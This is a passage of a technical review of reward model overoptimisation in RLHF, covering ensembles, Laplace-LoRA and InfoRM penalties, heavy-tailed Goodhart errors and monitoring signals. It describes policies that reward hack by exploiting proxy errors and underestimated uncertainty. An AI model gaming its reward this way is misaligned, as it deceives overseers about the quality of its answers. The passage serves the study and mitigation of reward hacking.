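with constants that depend on the proxy's size and data. They chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. It peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the KL divergence of the peak would wipe out the whole gain if the formula holds that far.

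Larger proxy reward models and more data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the two methods need separate curves of gain against KL.

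"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result still supports judging an uncertainty penalty by the gold score at equal KL divergence.

### Ensembles, and the errors their members share

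*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same data, that differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the examples. The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They repeated all the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters disagree about that often.

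For best-of-n they drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours to generate and score. With clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models. Most of that gain must come from having five models, because the mean, which isn't cautious at all, shared in it. With flipped labels the ensembles gained up to about 75%, and here caution mattered more. The mean overoptimised, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. (A percentage change in a reward depends on where the scale has its zero, so the shapes of the curves are firmer evidence than these figures.)

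Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the same stability required a strength of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. The KL penalty seems to complement both ensemble methods by keeping the policy where the members' disagreement is still informative.

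A variance coefficient of 0.5 worked best in best-of-n, although many other values worked too. The derived rule gives this coefficient when $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the KL strength that worked for PPO, the coefficient would be 50, which is 100 times as high.

Five ensemble members that share a pretrained network will also share some of its mistakes. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation between members is then only 0.32, and averaging all five lowers the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.96. The spread between members is therefore about a third of what it should be to match the ensemble's error, and adding members won't change that.

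Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Helping or Herding?*. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, ensembles reduced reward hacking, but a policy could still overoptimise all the members at once. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better, according to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). This is expected, since separate pretraining should lower the correlation between members. It can't remove errors that come from the preference data, because every member learns from the same raters. Eisenstein and colleagues also found, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* reports, that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

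Most developers cannot pretrain each ensemble member separately, so much of the later work is on getting varied members with less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts several linear heads on one shared encoder and takes the minimum of their reward estimates. This adds little computation, but the heads all use the same features. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in which ensembles of LoRA adapters matched ensembles of full models in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of last layers brought limited improvement.

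In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2023), Zhai and colleagues object that ordinary LoRA ensembles are too uniform. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters' weights apart, then subtract the members' disagreement from the reward during policy training. Different weights don't guarantee that the adapters disagree more on unfamiliar answers than on familiar ones. If the extra disagreement is equally large on both, it lowers every reward by the same amount and doesn't change how the answers rank. Even LoRA ensembles add memory and computation to every training step, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as its reason for seeking an uncertainty estimate that works with any already trained reward model.

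### Laplace-LoRA in place of an ensemble

Yang and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single Bayesian reward model. They applied Laplace-LoRA to a 70-million-parameter proxy and subtracted either $k$ standard deviations or $k$ times the variance from each reward. The rest of the design, including the 12,500 answers per prompt, came from Coste and colleagues.

With the unpenalised proxy, the gold score began to fall at very large $n$. Both penalties improved the score considerably, especially at high KL divergence, where the unpenalised choices are least trustworthy. The variance penalty may have been slightly better at low divergence. Raising $k$ from 10 to 30 hurt the gold score more under the standard-deviation penalty than under the variance penalty, possibly because squaring makes small deviations smaller. At $k = 30$, an answer with a standard deviation of 0.1 loses 3 points under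 the standard-deviation penalty but only 0.3 under the variance penalty, which therefore barely affects well-supported answers.

The shorter version of the paper reports only best-of-n experiments. The longer version concludes that the benefit "also holds in RLHF", where Laplace-LoRA reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. Its appendix gives settings for supervised fine-tuning and reward model training but not for reinforcement learning, so the best-of-n result is easier to reproduce.

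A method that works in best-of-n may still fail in reinforcement learning, because best-of-n can only choose from what the starting model writes. With 12,500 samples it finds answers that are rare under that model, but reinforcement learning changes the model at every step and can reach text that no feasible number of samples would contain.

### Larger and more recent models

A 70-million-parameter reward model is very small by current standards, and direct tests of a variance penalty on large recent models are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from related methods.

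Miao and colleagues penalise distance instead of disagreement. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector $z$. They compute the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of these vectors for answers from the starting model, and during reinforcement learning they charge the policy according to

$$D^2 = (z - m)^\top S^{-1} (z - m),$$

the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if it lies in a direction where ordinary answers hardly vary. The variance of a Bayesian linear head, $z^\top H^{-1} z$, has a similar form, and they prove that their charge is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space. Policies trained with it did better in GPT-4's judgement than policies trained against InfoRM without it.

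This method could catch answer C where an ensemble would not, because an ensemble's members may agree on an answer even when its vector is unusual. It would miss C if the compressed vector looked ordinary. It also penalises a policy for any departure from the starting model's usual answers, even when the new answers are good, and regardless of what the preference data contain about them.

Results with other uses of uncertainty have been weaker. Hong, Tang and Wang's evidence-weighted reward made no clear difference on mathematics problems, and the *RewardUQ* comparison trained no policies. The clearest successes therefore still come from experiments with small proxy reward models, judged by a gold model, and a coefficient tuned in those experiments may not suit a large reward model.

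### Where caution can fail

When the reward includes an uncertainty penalty, the policy can raise its reward by finding answers whose uncertainty the reward model underestimates. Developers typically check the uncertainty estimates on answers from the starting model, but training moves the policy towards answers on which nobody has checked them. The overoptimisation that remained in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs may be an example of this. Their small KL penalty is the best available remedy because it slows the policy's drift. Developers can also repeat the check on labelled answers from the current policy, but neither step makes the estimates reliable on answers far from all the data.

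Caution also lowers the expected reward when the estimates are right. If the distributions for answers A and B are correct and independent, B has about a 74% chance of being the better answer, and choosing A loses one unit of reward on average. A penalty that makes this choice on every prompt keeps the policy close to answers whose rewards are already fairly certain. That may suit a medical assistant, but not a developer who wants the model to find solutions that raters have not seen before. The developer can avoid the loss if people can rate answers like B, since a few labels would settle whether the high score is deserved.

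The drawback is even greater if the penalty includes disagreement among raters. Singha's method discounts rewards for both kinds of uncertainty. With the birthday toasts, it would push a policy away from a joke that 60% of people prefer and towards something bland that nobody feels strongly about.

Kwa and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raise a problem that concerns the KL penalty on which all these methods lean. It can fail if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose one answer in 100 million has an error of 10,000 or more, as it would if the chance of an error above $t$ were $1/t^2$. A policy that gives such answers a total probability of 1% raises its expected reward by about 100, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only

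$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.13.$$

Errors of a million have a probability of one in $10^{12}$. If the policy raises the probability of answers with such errors to 0.1%, its expected reward rises by 1,000 at a divergence of only 0.02. The policy can therefore gain ever larger expected rewards at ever smaller divergences, while 99.9% of its answers stay as they were. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the one-in-100-million answer has an error of only 5.6, and raising its probability to 1% would increase the expected reward by only 0.06.

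It is less clear how much this problem matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. A reward that is a linear function of normalised features is also bounded, which rules out infinite rewards, though a bound of several hundred would be too loose to give much reassurance. Developers can check for heavy tails by plotting the highest rewards among many thousands of samples, and can clip extreme rewards before training as a simple precaution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests penalising by low quantiles when the uncertainty distribution has heavy tails, because the exponential average in its own formula then becomes unstable.

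The most general doubt about these experiments concerns the gold models. Using one in place of people is understandable, since people would have had to judge 12.5 million answers in one of Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. But a gold model is a neural network with errors of its own, and these experiments count a policy that exploits those errors as a success. The gold model is also perfectly consistent. The noisy experiments add label flips at random, whereas real raters share errors, such as favouring assured prose, and these shared errors produce answers like C. Gold-model experiments therefore probably make uncertainty penalties look better than they would with people, and they are more useful for comparing penalties than for predicting how much a given penalty will help.

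### What to watch, and when to collect new preferences

The reward is a poor measure of progress during training because it rises whether or not the policy is improving. Raters' judgments of the policy's current answers are the most important sign, so the developer can have people compare these answers with those from an earlier checkpoint at several points in the run. If the reward has clearly risen between the two but the raters have no preference, the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

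Some signals need no labels and can be tracked continuously, such as the average uncertainty of the policy's answers relative to the starting model's. A steady rise means the policy is leaving the region the data cover, and a rise in reward that comes mainly from uncertain answers is suspect. Miao and colleagues propose counting outliers. Under a Gaussian assumption, the squared distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so about 1% of ordinary answers should fall beyond its 99th percentile. A share well above 1% among the policy's answers is a warning, and Miao and colleagues use this share to decide when to stop training and to choose settings. Answer length, formatting and repeated phrases are worth plotting too.

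None of these signals would reveal answer C, because all members agree on it and its features may look normal. The only protection is to have people read a random sample of the highest-scoring answers, regardless of uncertainty. If 5% of those answers are seriously overrated, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

When warning signs appear, the developer can strengthen the penalty, stop at an earlier checkpoint or collect new preferences. A stronger penalty is reasonable if the overrated answers have clearly higher uncertainty than the good ones. Otherwise, it can penalise good answers as much as overrated ones, and collecting new preferences is better. New preferences are also better when raters keep approving of answers that the penalty suppresses, or when the reward model ranks pairs from the current policy much less accurately than its original held-out pairs.

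It matters where those labels come from. Aouad and colleagues measured how the best achievable gold score grows with the number of comparisons $M$. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and the training sets 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers from the starting model. No proxy had an uncertainty penalty. In their theory, a policy with a KL budget of $K$ can gain at most about

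$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log (qM)\}},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $q$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The peak scores fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ very well. For the smallest proxy a line in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is slow either way. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 11%. The same tenfold increase would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

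The theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Labelling the current policy's answers breaks that assumption, but it directly targets the errors the policy has found. A few hundred such comparisons may therefore help more than many thousands of the original kind, although the paper's experiments don't test this.

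A sensible batch would include answers with high scores and high uncertainty, like B, and a random sample of the other high-scoring answers, in case some are like C. The developer adds these pairs to the old data, retrains the reward model, checks the new uncertainty estimate on unseen pairs, and resumes training the policy from a checkpoint that raters still preferred. Where human labels are slow, a more capable language model can do some of the labelling. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes a method from Xu and colleagues (2026) that sends this stronger model the cases on which the reward model is uncertain. The method gives better-informed judgments of answers like B, but it never sends C to the stronger model.
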